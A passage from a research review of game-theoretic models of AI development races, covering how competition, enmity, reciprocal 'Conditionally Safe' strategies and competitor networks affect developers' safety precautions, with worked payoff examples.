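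A careless laggard can erode the leaders' caution by overtaking them or by making them drop precautions to protect their lead. Strategic models of technology races include the second effect, but models of copying leave it out.

### A threat can be enough

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

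A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so the risk here is shared. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − η, where η is the *enmity* between them. A team doesn't care who wins when η = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when η = 1.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the leader and the runner-up. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the leader's safety level is

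Δ/η, or 1 if Δ is larger than η.

Suppose the leader's safety level is S. The runner-up can win by setting its own level just below S − Δ, for a payoff of about S − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets S(1 − η). Undercutting is better if S − Δ > S(1 − η), which means S > Δ/η. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/η without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. If the enmity is 1, the probability rises to 80%. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

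The leader always wins this race, so it never sees a careless rival succeed. It gives up its precautions because it knows what the runner-up would do if the leader were more careful. Teams further back don't affect the leader's choice. Extra teams still make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because they make the top two likely to be closer together.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge can be harmful. Their formulas give the following disaster probabilities for two teams.

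| What each team knows | η = 1, μ = 2 | η = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it knows only its own capability, it takes more risk when it is weak. If it also knows its rivals' capabilities, it takes more risk when the race is close.

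The result for the leader depends on both teams choosing their safety levels once, at the same time. A leader that could watch its rival and respond later, like the one above that can wait 79 rounds, would have less reason to give up its precautions in advance. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage.

### When the better developer may still lose

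Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. Two states compete, and one whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and an 88% chance if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader's safety level is again Δ/η. The laggard's is lower by a factor of 1 − η. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2.

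When the race's decisiveness, m, is close to zero, both states take every precaution, because cutting corners barely improves their chances of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

Decisiveness also affects whether a leader should reveal how far ahead it is. If states know only their own capabilities, the weakest take the fewest precautions. Publishing everyone's capabilities shows a distant laggard that it has little chance, so the laggard competes less, but publishing also shows close rivals that they are close. In one of the simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, openness makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that.

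Two extensions concern careless rivals. In the first, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and a state that minds it a great deal takes fewer precautions when its rival minds it less than when its rival minds it equally. This is close to the worry about a reckless minority, except that the rival differs in its values, whether it is ahead or behind. In the second, the loser's conduct also adds to the risk, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Both states then become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

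### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

Neither of these models lets a developer wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, adds this choice. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work. Below level 3, deploying it may win the race, achieve nothing, or cause a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by η, which is less than 1.

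A simplified calculation shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose that a state at level 1 expects to lose the race if it waits, with a loss of η from losing and 1 from disaster. Let a be the probability that an attempt ends the race, in either victory or disaster, and let d be the probability that it ends in disaster. The attempt avoids an expected loss of ηa but adds an expected loss of d, so it is worth making if ηa > d.

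Once the laggard catches up with a leader at level 2, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with a smaller disaster probability d′. It also has an even chance of winning if it waits, so an attempt avoids an expected loss of only η/2. The laggard then deploys if ηa > 2d′.

In one of the paper's examples, d is 11% and d′ is 1%. By this calculation, tied states deploy once ηa exceeds 0.02, while a laggard deploys only once it exceeds 0.11. Between these values, the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. Above 0.11, catching up makes the race safer, because the former laggard no longer needs to take an 11% risk with each attempt. The paper's exact threshold also reflects the chance of catching up, but the laggard still deploys if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. Otherwise it waits until it has caught up.

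A risk-taking laggard can make the leader take more risks too. If a disaster would harm both, the leader may deploy a riskier system to win before the laggard causes one. This motive disappears when risk is private, meaning that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, although Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case.

Safety research can also backfire by making a laggard more willing to gamble. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, all states deploy their most powerful versions if the probability of disaster is below about 17%. Slightly above that, the laggard can do better by holding back. Research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore lead the laggard to deploy its most powerful version too, raising the overall probability of disaster.

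### When the leader stays cautious

A leader may pause even when a laggard races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does harm C to each state, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. For some values of C, the leader pauses while the laggard races, a situation the researchers call *Subversion*.

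Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 88% of contests in which both states behaved alike. By their formulas, if the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause if C is above about 1.4, while the laggard prefers to race if C is below about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses even though the laggard races.

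The leader is more likely to match a close rival. At C = 3, when the laggard races, the leader does better by racing too only if it would win fewer than about 80% of even contests. The leader makes this decision once, whereas firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, and a leader may race for a while and then pause as its rival catches up.

### Which laggards are dangerous

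Broadly, a laggard is dangerous in these models when it dreads losing and is close enough to win by cutting corners. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader gives up some safety only if the gap is smaller than the enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find much the same when capabilities are public and the race is decisive, and Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard with poor technology holds back however much it dreads losing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a very distant laggard does race, but mostly because it has so little chance of winning and therefore of causing a catastrophe. Against a leader that would win 99% of even contests, a laggard that races alone wins about 4.3% of the time and causes a catastrophe about 0.65% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han found in an experiment that people who fell behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, which gives some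 support to the idea that position matters.

The models give different results for what happens when the laggard catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is the worst case because the leader's safety level falls to zero, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, a tie can be safer than a small gap. The difference probably comes from whether rivals can wait. Tied rivals that can wait each have an even chance of being first to a safe version, while those that must choose immediately can win only by being less careful than the other.

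Most of this work is about states, and it isn't obvious how much enmity there is between companies. A company that comes second may still have a profitable business, which suggests a low η. But if its managers believe that the first company to build very advanced AI will take the whole market, or can't be trusted with the technology, η could be close to 1. A leader's caution may therefore depend on both the size of its lead and how much its nearest rival thinks it would lose by coming second.

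Developers may also be wrong about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The leader had acted like a laggard because it believed it was behind. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, and building missiles quickly is only loosely comparable to skipping safety tests.

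## Cautious developers that answer unsafe play in kind

A leading developer can adopt a rule of taking precautions only as long as its rival does. Some developers' written safety policies contain a mild version of this rule. The rule might keep both developers cautious, because a rival gains less from a shortcut if it expects the leader to take one too. But it might also spread carelessness from one developer to another.

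The simplest such rule is *Conditionally Safe*, from Han and colleagues' race, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Game theorists call it Tit-for-Tat. Fernández Domingos and Han added *Conditionally Antisocial Safe*, which differs only in starting Unsafe, because many people in their experiment began Unsafe and then responded to their opponent. Below, "the opener" means a developer that uses this second strategy.

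### A half-step lead

The 2026 race has no finishing line. It lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later round, so its expected length is nine rounds. As before, a Safe developer advances 1 step per round and an Unsafe one 1.5 steps. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied developers get 50 each. In each round, two Safe developers earn 1 each and two Unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the Safe one earns 0.6.

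A developer that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the developer played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A developer that finishes behind faces no such risk.

Two developers that always play Safe tie and earn 50 + 9 = 59 each. Suppose an opener replaces one of them. It plays Unsafe once, gains half a step, sees that its rival played Safe, and plays Safe from then on. That half-step always wins it the whole prize. Before setbacks, the opener earns 100 + 2.4 + 8 = 110.4 on average. Playing Unsafe in one round out of about nine carries a risk of only about 12% even when the maximum risk is 0.9, so the opener still expects 97.4. It expects 101.8 when the maximum is 0.6.

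A developer that is Unsafe in every round does much worse against the same rival, scoring 48.6 at a maximum risk of 0.6 and 12.2 at 0.9. Unconditional caution therefore keeps out developers that always act unsafely, but not those that act unsafely only once.

The table gives expected payoffs for all four strategies. Where a payoff depends on the maximum risk, the first number is for 0.6 and the second for 0.9.

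| Own strategy / rival's strategy | Always Safe | Conditionally Safe | Opener | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Conditionally Safe | 59 | 59 | 26.6 / 22.4 | 16.6 |
| Opener | 101.8 / 97.4 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

The opener cannot keep its lead against a Conditionally Safe rival. In round 2, the rival copies the opener's Unsafe move from round 1 and the opener copies the rival's Safe one, and the two keep alternating.

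| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe rival | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Opener's lead afterwards | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The opener now wins only if the race ends after an odd number of rounds, which has a probability of 5/9, and otherwise splits the prize. It also plays Unsafe in at least half the rounds instead of only one, so at a maximum risk of 0.9 its chance of a setback is between 45% and 54%. Its expected payoff at that risk falls from 97.4 to 46.6, well below the 59 it would earn by playing Conditionally Safe. At a maximum risk of 0.6, the payoff falls from 101.8 to 61.6, still slightly more than 59. Conditionally Safe developers keep out the opener only when the maximum risk is above about 0.65.

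The supplement to the 2026 paper supports this: Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because the opener always beats it by half a step. At risk levels of 0.1 and 0.6, the only equilibria consist of Always Unsafe and the opener, which play identically against each other. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is Conditionally Safe.

### What the model predicts

When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated 100 developers in their reference case, the most common strategy changed from Always Unsafe to the opener at a maximum risk of 0.2, and from the opener to Conditionally Safe at 0.6. Behaviour changed much more abruptly. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that 99.2% of choices were Unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1, 98.0% at 0.6 and 1.9% at 0.9. At 0.6, a population made up mostly of conditional developers therefore chose Unsafe almost as often as one that never takes precautions.

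The opener replaces Always Unsafe as the risk grows because it does better against the few Safe developers that random changes keep introducing. Playing Unsafe throughout earns more against them when the risk is low, but at higher risk it is better to take the half-step and then slow down if the rival allows it. Against an even mix of Always Safe and Conditionally Safe rivals, the opener earns more than Always Unsafe once the maximum risk is above about 0.22, close to the 0.2 at which the simulations show the change.

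The 99% figure at a maximum risk of 0.1 doesn't represent a loss to the developers. Two that always play Unsafe earn 68 each before setbacks, so they do better than two Safe ones, which earn 59 each, unless the maximum risk is above about 0.13. At a maximum risk of 0.6, the Unsafe pair end up with only 27.2 each.

At 0.6, how reliably caution fails depends on how closely developers attend to payoffs (β). In a Conditionally Safe population, a lone opener's payoff is only 2.6 higher than the others'. A developer that compares itself with the opener copies it 99.5% of the time at the reference value, β = 2, but 50.7% of the time, close to chance, at β = 0.01, the value that best fitted the human choices.

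### Deterrence and contagion

Responding to unsafe play in kind takes away most of what a developer would have gained by cheating, but it also makes a second developer Unsafe.

When one opener races one Always Safe rival at a maximum risk of 0.9, the race contains a single Unsafe move, and the chance that anyone suffers a setback is about 12%. If the rival is Conditionally Safe instead, one of the two developers plays Unsafe in every round. The chance of at least one setback then rises to about 60%, provided that tied developers' setbacks are independent, and the pair's combined expected payoff falls from 106 to 69. Answering in kind still benefits the Conditionally Safe developer, which earns 22.4 instead of 8.6, so its threat to do so is believable.

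A population of Conditionally Safe developers may therefore be either the safest or nearly the most dangerous, depending on whether anyone acts unsafely first. Until then, an observer who sees five developers taking precautions can't tell whether they are Conditionally Safe or Always Safe, although one shortcut would have very different consequences in the two cases.

When everyone is Safe, the two kinds of caution earn the same, so developers can drift from one to the other. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) describes how unconditional cooperators can gradually replace reciprocal ones, leaving easy victims for defectors. In the 2026 race at a maximum risk of 0.9, the opener can invade once more than about 24% of an otherwise Conditionally Safe population is Always Safe. At 0.7, about 5% is enough. At least in this model, then,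 developers that never compromise on safety make the convention easier to break. Occasional cheats limit the drift because they hurt Always Safe developers more than Conditionally Safe ones. Always Safe remains very rare in the simulations, where random changes keep introducing such cheats.

### When the reply comes too late

The result at 0.9 holds against the three other strategies in the model, but a developer could cheat in other ways. Suppose it plays Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and then copies its rival. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending before the rival can reply, in which case the cheating developer wins having played Unsafe only once. If the race continues, the two alternate as before. Against a Conditionally Safe rival at a maximum risk of 0.9, the cheating developer expects about 67, compared with 59 for staying Safe. It would still do better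 than by staying Safe at a maximum risk of 1.

So reciprocal caution would not be an equilibrium in this race if developers could choose when to cheat. Retaliation restrains a rival only if enough of the race remains for it to matter. The experiment's rules make this problem severe, because the race has a one-in-five chance of ending each round and half a step can decide the prize. In a longer race, the end would be less likely to come before the retaliation, so cheating late would be less attractive.

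The recovery of caution also depends on the rule that losers never suffer setbacks. At a maximum risk of 0.9, a lone Conditionally Safe developer among Always Unsafe ones earns 16.6 while they earn 6.8, so its strategy spreads. Yet it plays Unsafe in every round after the first, and it avoids setbacks only because it stays half a step behind and never wins. Fernández Domingos and Han note that staying behind on purpose is safer than winning when the risk is high. If losers could also suffer setbacks, the lone developer would earn only about 3.3, and the Always Unsafe population could keep it out. The rule doesn't affect whether an established cautious convention can resist the opener, because the opener always wins or ties.

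### Mistakes

A developer may skip a precaution by accident, for example because an engineer runs the wrong version of a test or a manager misjudges how long the test needs. If both developers are Conditionally Safe, one such mistake has the same effect as the opener's first move: the rival responds with unsafe play, the first developer does the same in return, and they continue to alternate. At a maximum risk of 0.9, a first-round mistake leaves the developer that made it with a payoff of 46.6 and its rival with 22.4, when both would otherwise have had 59.

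If each developer makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions, about one race in six contains at least one mistake. A further mistake can end the alternation, but it is as likely to leave both developers Unsafe as to make both Safe again. In a very long race, they would spend a quarter of the time both Safe, a quarter both Unsafe and half alternating, no matter how rare mistakes were. The effect is smaller in short races. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, which studies reciprocal strategies that depend on several past rounds, finds that almost all of its cooperative strategies remain approximate equilibria when mistakes are extremely rare.

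The usual remedy is forgiveness. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of games among players on networks, describes two versions. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and Generous Tit-for-Tat ignores some defections at random. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Tit for Two Tats stops chains of retaliation and still resists exploitation, but Yi and colleagues give an example in which a rival exploits it repeatedly.

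In the 2026 race, forgiveness is dangerous because a single unanswered Unsafe round wins everything. A developer that waits for two in a row never responds to the opener, so the opener gets a payoff of 97.4 against it, the same as against Always Safe. Random forgiveness is not much safer. At a maximum risk of 0.9, ignoring about one Unsafe round in ten is enough to make the opener's strategy worthwhile. At 0.6, the opener gains even against a rival that always replies, which leaves no room for forgiveness.

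Yi and colleagues searched all 65,536 strategies that respond to the last two rounds for one that could repair mistakes without inviting exploitation. The strategy they found normally copies the rival's last move, but does the opposite after its own mistake. It returns to copying once both cooperate again, or once the rival alone defects twice in a row. The sequence below shows what happens when two developers using this strategy are racing and one slips.

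| Round | 1 (mistake) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that slipped | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Its rival | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

By round 4, both developers are playing Safe and each has played Unsafe twice, so neither has a lead. This matters more in a race than in an ordinary repeated game, because returning to Safe does not remove a lead a developer has already gained. At a maximum risk of 0.9, both developers would expect about 47.

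The rule avoids drift by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which would be a serious fault in an AI race. After one slip against an Always Safe rival, the developer would keep playing Unsafe indefinitely. The developer also needs to know that it was the one that slipped, and Yi and colleagues assume that both players see every move correctly. If a developer wrongly believes that its rival has skipped a test, neither will think that it is responsible for restoring cooperation.

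### Short races, long races and groups

Answering unsafe play in kind does not change the early-regime cut-offs in Han and colleagues' race model, because the Unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and keeps its lead. The cautious developer's switch to unsafe play can reduce only the Unsafe developer's market income, which is tiny compared with the prize.

The prize also dominates the 2026 race, yet conditional play matters a great deal there because the model includes a strategy that the earlier one lacked, in which a developer plays unsafe once and then slows down. Reciprocity helps against this strategy. It makes little difference against Always Unsafe, which, as in the earlier model, earns about the same against both kinds of cautious rival (48.6 and 47.4 at a maximum risk of 0.6).

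In the late regime of the earlier model, the two kinds of caution do give different results. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of detection, Always Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when the disaster probability is above 0.64. The threshold for Conditionally Safe is 0.25. A Conditionally Safe developer loses one round of income to an Unsafe rival and then competes on equal terms, while an Always Safe developer stays at a disadvantage.

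Part of that advantage comes from how the model counts risk. A Conditionally Safe developer facing an Unsafe one is Unsafe in nearly every round, but its payoff in the model includes no chance of disaster. If the model assigned it the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.50 instead of 0.25, and conditional caution would still be more robust than unconditional caution, but by much less. Always Safe has the lower threshold if outsiders catch Unsafe developers in more than about 40% of rounds, because a Conditionally Safe developer also gets caught when it answers unsafe play in kind.

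With more than two developers, a cautious developer can't direct its response only at the one that was Unsafe. In the group version of Han and colleagues' race, a Conditionally Safe developer stays Safe only if everyone was Safe in the previous round. Four such leaders and one careless laggard would all be Unsafe from the second round on. A mistake also does more harm than it does between two developers, who would take turns being Unsafe after it. Among five Conditionally Safe developers, the others respond to the mistake, then to one another's responses, and within two rounds all five are Unsafe for good. If each makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions, every round has about a 5% chance of starting this collapse. A rule that tolerated one Unsafe developer would prevent the collapse, but it would also let that developer keep its lead.

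### Retaliation against a laggard

A laggard is harder to deter because it has less to lose. Suppose the 2026 race begins with one developer half a step behind. If both play Safe, the laggard wins no prize and earns 9. If it plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies a Conditionally Safe leader, it ties whenever the race ends after an odd number of rounds, and its expected payoff is about 24 at a maximum risk of 0.9. The threat of a reply, which deterred an equal from opening with Unsafe, does not deter this laggard at any level of risk.

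Answering unsafe play in kind can also hurt the leader. If its lead is too large for the laggard to close, a leader that stays Safe against an Always Unsafe laggard is certain to win and earns 105.4. A Conditionally Safe leader copies the laggard anyway, playing Unsafe in all but one round, and its expected payoff falls to about 25 at a maximum risk of 0.9. Neither conditional strategy depends on who is ahead, and Fernández Domingos and Han present both as rough approximations of behaviour that depends on the gap. A leader that responded in kind only when the laggard could catch up would avoid this loss, but it would be most likely to drop its precautions in a close race.

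## How the network of competitors changes the outcome

In most of the races so far, any developer was equally likely to face any other, which makes the population *well-mixed*. Real companies compete with only some firms. A company that sells a chatbot, a coding tool and a system for reading X-rays has rivals in three markets, while a start-up that sells only an X-ray system has rivals in one. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed Han and colleagues' race on a network to see whether this changes the outcome. Linked firms race each other, and each may copy the other.

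On a *square lattice*, every firm has four rivals, like a chessboard square and the four squares that share its sides. On a *scale-free network*, most firms have few links, while a few *hubs* have many. Cimpeanu and colleagues grew these networks one firm at a time, linking each new firm to two existing ones and favouring those that already had many links. In a network of 1,000 firms built this way, the average firm has four links, about half have only two, and the largest hub has around 60. They also used a growth rule that produces more *clustering*, meaning that a firm's rivals often compete with each other.

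### What the simulations found

Each firm starts at random as either Always Safe or Always Unsafe. In every step, all the firms race their neighbours and add up their payoffs. One randomly chosen firm then compares its total with a random neighbour's and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability set by the Fermi rule with β = 1. The well-mixed population has 100 firms, the lattice 1,024 and each scale-free network 1,000.

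The market, the safety cost and the prize are the same as in the first race table. Cimpeanu and colleagues tried speeds s from 1 to 5 and disaster probabilities p_r from 0 to 1, in early-regime races of 100 steps and late-regime races of a million. They averaged 25 runs for each setting.

The lattice made almost no difference. Slightly more firms were Safe near the cut-off for risk dominance, and giving each firm eight neighbours instead of four changed little. But a lattice greatly widened the conditions under which secure behaviour prevailed in the model of computer attack and defence in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026).

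Scale-free networks, by contrast, made Unsafe rarer at almost all settings, especially with high clustering. In the early regime with s = 1.5, caution is risk-dominant in a well-mixed population only if p_r is above 0.78. On scale-free networks, caution was already much more common at 0.65, and high clustering brought a clear improvement at 0.5. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, which starts at 0.33, these networks didn't help.

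Clustering may have a drawback. *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008) reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, clustering keeps nearly everyone cooperating at higher levels of temptation, but that when cooperation does collapse, it does so more suddenly.

### Why hubs matter

In the early regime with s = 1.5, p_r = 0.5 and a 50% chance per round that outsiders catch an Unsafe firm, two Safe firms average 51 each per round. An Unsafe firm averages 75.6 against a Safe one, which gets 1.8, and two Unsafe firms average 38.25 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so Unsafe takes over in a large well-mixed population.

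The table shows the total payoff of a hub with 60 links.

| Hub's strategy | Half its neighbours are Safe | All its neighbours have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,584 | 3,060 |
| Unsafe | 3,416 | 2,295 |

Most of the hub's neighbours run only two or three races, so they earn far less than the hub and tend to copy its strategy, whether Safe or Unsafe. A Safe hub's income nearly doubles as they copy it, but an Unsafe hub's income falls because it runs out of Safe rivals to beat.

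In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) describe how defecting hubs then come to cooperate. The players connected to each hub first copy its strategy. Hubs compare payoffs with each other less often and tend to do so later, by which time the cooperating hub has the higher payoff. The defecting hub copies the cooperating one, and the defecting hub's imitators then switch too. In one of their simulations, cooperation rose rapidly once the last defecting hub had switched.

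In the AI race, a Safe hub surrounded by Safe firms earns more than an equally large Unsafe hub surrounded by Unsafe firms if 51 > 76.5(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1/3. Safety becomes better for developers as a group above the same threshold, 1 − 1/s. Hubs therefore favor safety because the firms around them copy them. Each hub ends up competing mostly with firms that use its own strategy, so an Unsafe hub can't keep profiting from other firms' caution. A large enough Unsafe hub can still earn more, however. At p_r = 0.5, it would need more than 80 links to earn more than a Safe hub with 60.

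In the early-regime simulations, hubs were Safe more often than smaller firms, most visibly at p_r = 0.65 and 0.78. In the late regime, hubs leaned towards Unsafe, even in some cases where Safe was better for everyone. With p_r = 0.3 and a 60% chance of detection, a Safe firm earns about 1.0 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe firm earns 0.7 and 0.9 respectively.

Adding up payoffs across links can explain how Unsafe behaviour survives there. An Unsafe hub with 60 Unsafe neighbours earns about 54, while a Safe neighbour with two links earns at most about 4, so the hub has almost no chance of copying it. But this doesn't explain why hubs lean towards Unsafe instead of keeping whichever strategy they started with.

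### Making the best-connected firms permanently Safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some firms permanently Safe, so that they never copied anyone. They began with the largest hub and worked down through the best-connected 10% of firms. In the early regime at p_r = 0.5, Unsafe became much rarer as they converted the hubs. Converting medium-sized firms had a smaller effect, which soon levelled off. Converting the same firms in reverse order, with the largest hubs last, didn't produce the same sharp improvement.

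In the late regime, a single permanently Safe firm, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make every other firm Safe if it occupied the largest hub. This happened even at p_r = 0.1, where two Unsafe firms would have earned more than two Safe ones. The hub's influence therefore doesn't depend on whether its policy is good for the firms that copy it.

A few safe, well-connected firms weren't always enough to make the others safe. The supplement to *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; an earlier version of the study) describes early-regime simulations in which only a tenth of the hubs, chosen at random, were permanently Safe. Adding 10 million to these firms' payoffs, so that any firm that looked at them would copy them, improved the outcome very little.

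Research on other games also suggests that position matters. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports simulations in which programs that always cooperate have more influence from central positions in very uneven networks. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, placed permanent cooperators at random instead. In a prisoner's dilemma on a scale-free network, cooperation among the other players rose markedly once permanent cooperators made up more than about 25% of the population. In a well-mixed population where strategies spread by the Fermi rule, they found such a tipping point in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Under another common rule for how strategies spread, a tipping point appeared at about 30% in every game they studied.

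### A careless firm at the edge or at a hub

Under the same payoffs, a careless laggard would influence small rivals more than well-connected ones. Suppose that p_r is 0.5 and every firm is Safe except a laggard with two links, which earns about 151 from its two races. A rival hub with 60 links earns about 3,011, so it has no reason to copy the laggard, and the laggard will copy the hub if it compares their payoffs. Any rival with four or more links also earns more than the laggard. A rival with only two links earns about 53 and would probably copy the laggard, so carelessness could spread among small firms at the edge of the network. In a large well-mixed population with the same p_r, it could spread to every firm.

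A careless firm at a hub could do far more damage. Suppose that p_r is 0.9 and a permanently Unsafe firm has 60 links. Once all its neighbours are Unsafe, it earns only 7.65 per race but 459 in total. A Safe neighbour that races this hub and one Safe firm earns about 53. If it copies the hub, its payoff falls to about 23. It copies because the hub has a higher total, which comes only from running more races.

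Other hubs would be harder to convert. A Safe hub with 60 links and Safe neighbours earns about 3,060, so it would copy the careless hub only if that hub had at least 6.7 times as many links. The careless hub would need only 2.2 times as many at p_r = 0.7.

A hub is a firm linked to many rivals in the race, but it need not have the most capable technology. A large technology company with products in many markets may have weaker AI models than a start-up with one product. Such a company would be the most worrying kind of laggard in this model.

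Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed some firms as permanently Unsafe, but only in a well-mixed population, where 10% of the firms had little effect on the rest. A small effect is expected because the other firms started out evenly split between Safe and Unsafe, so the permanent 10% raised the initial Unsafe share only from 50% to 55%. By the earlier threshold formula, that moves the cut-off for p_r from 0.78 to 0.79. If all the other firms had started Safe, a permanently Unsafe 10% would have broken the convention at any p_r below about 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a tiny minority.

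No later AI race model seems to have placed permanently Unsafe firms at hubs, so the best evidence comes from general games. *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (2017) made some players on a network permanent defectors and found that several of its results depended on which players were chosen. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), a defecting hub spreads defection to its neighbours but lowers its own payoff by doing so, much like the Unsafe hub in the table above.

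Links between hubs can either sustain cooperation or weaken it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that cooperation disappears if these links are cut, because a cooperating hub can then no longer convert a defecting one. But *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) finds that links between hubs can make cooperation fragile, because when one hub defects, others are likely to follow. It concludes that having many hubs doesn't protect cooperation unless the hubs themselves cooperate.

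Caution could also decline if careful hubs left the market, a form of displacement. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack* (2009) found that cooperation was very robust to removing players at random but declined quickly when the most connected players were removed.

### When the hubs lose their influence

All these advantages depend on adding up each firm's payoffs across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues instead divided each firm's total by its number of links, as if every additional race brought its own costs, scale-free networks gave nearly the same results as well-mixed populations and lattices. In part of the late regime, the scale-free networks produced slightly more unsafe behaviour.

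At p_r = 0.5, the laggard with two links averages 75.6 per race, while the Safe hub with 60 links averages 50.2. If the hub compares averages, it will almost certainly copy the laggard, which it would have ignored if it compared totals.

Szolnoki and colleagues studied the steps between totals and averages by giving each player a payoff of

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is its total, k is its number of links, and α runs from 0 (averages) to 1 (totals). Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. Strategies generally spread from well-connected players to poorly connected ones, but at α = 0 the direction reversed and only players with few links passed theirs on. Even a small advantage from having more links was enough to keep cooperators in the hubs most of the time, though they lost those positions more often.

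Whether AI firms resemble the model with total payoffs or the one with averages depends on how their managers judge rivals' success. A manager who looks at total profit will be impressed by a large company, while one who looks at profit margins or growth may be more impressed by a small, careless rival. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2014) gives the usual argument for averages, which is that maintaining many links may take resources. It also notes that the hubs' advantage can break down if some players copy the most common strategy among their neighbors instead of the one with the highest payoff.

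The model also treats every link as a separate race with its own prize of 10,000, so a hub with 60 links can win 60 prizes. This is reasonable if each race is for a different product market, but much less so if the prize is being first to build very advanced AI, which a firm can win only once.

Finally, the handful of leading AI developers hardly resemble a scale-free network, because nearly all of them compete with one another. If five firms all race each other, each has four links and none is a hub. Dividing every firm's total payoff by four doesn't change which firm earns more, so the choice between totals and averages affects only how strongly payoffs influence copying. Similarly, *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) finds that in larger networks the difference between totals and averages shrinks as the average number of links grows.

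The earlier calculations for five firms are therefore a better guide to competition among the leaders. Hubs may matter more for the many smaller companies that compete with one or two of the leaders in a single market. If those companies judge success by total profit, they are likely to imitate the leaders' safety practices, good or bad, and a careless small company would have little influence on the leaders.

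## Detection, sanctions and voluntary commitments in the models

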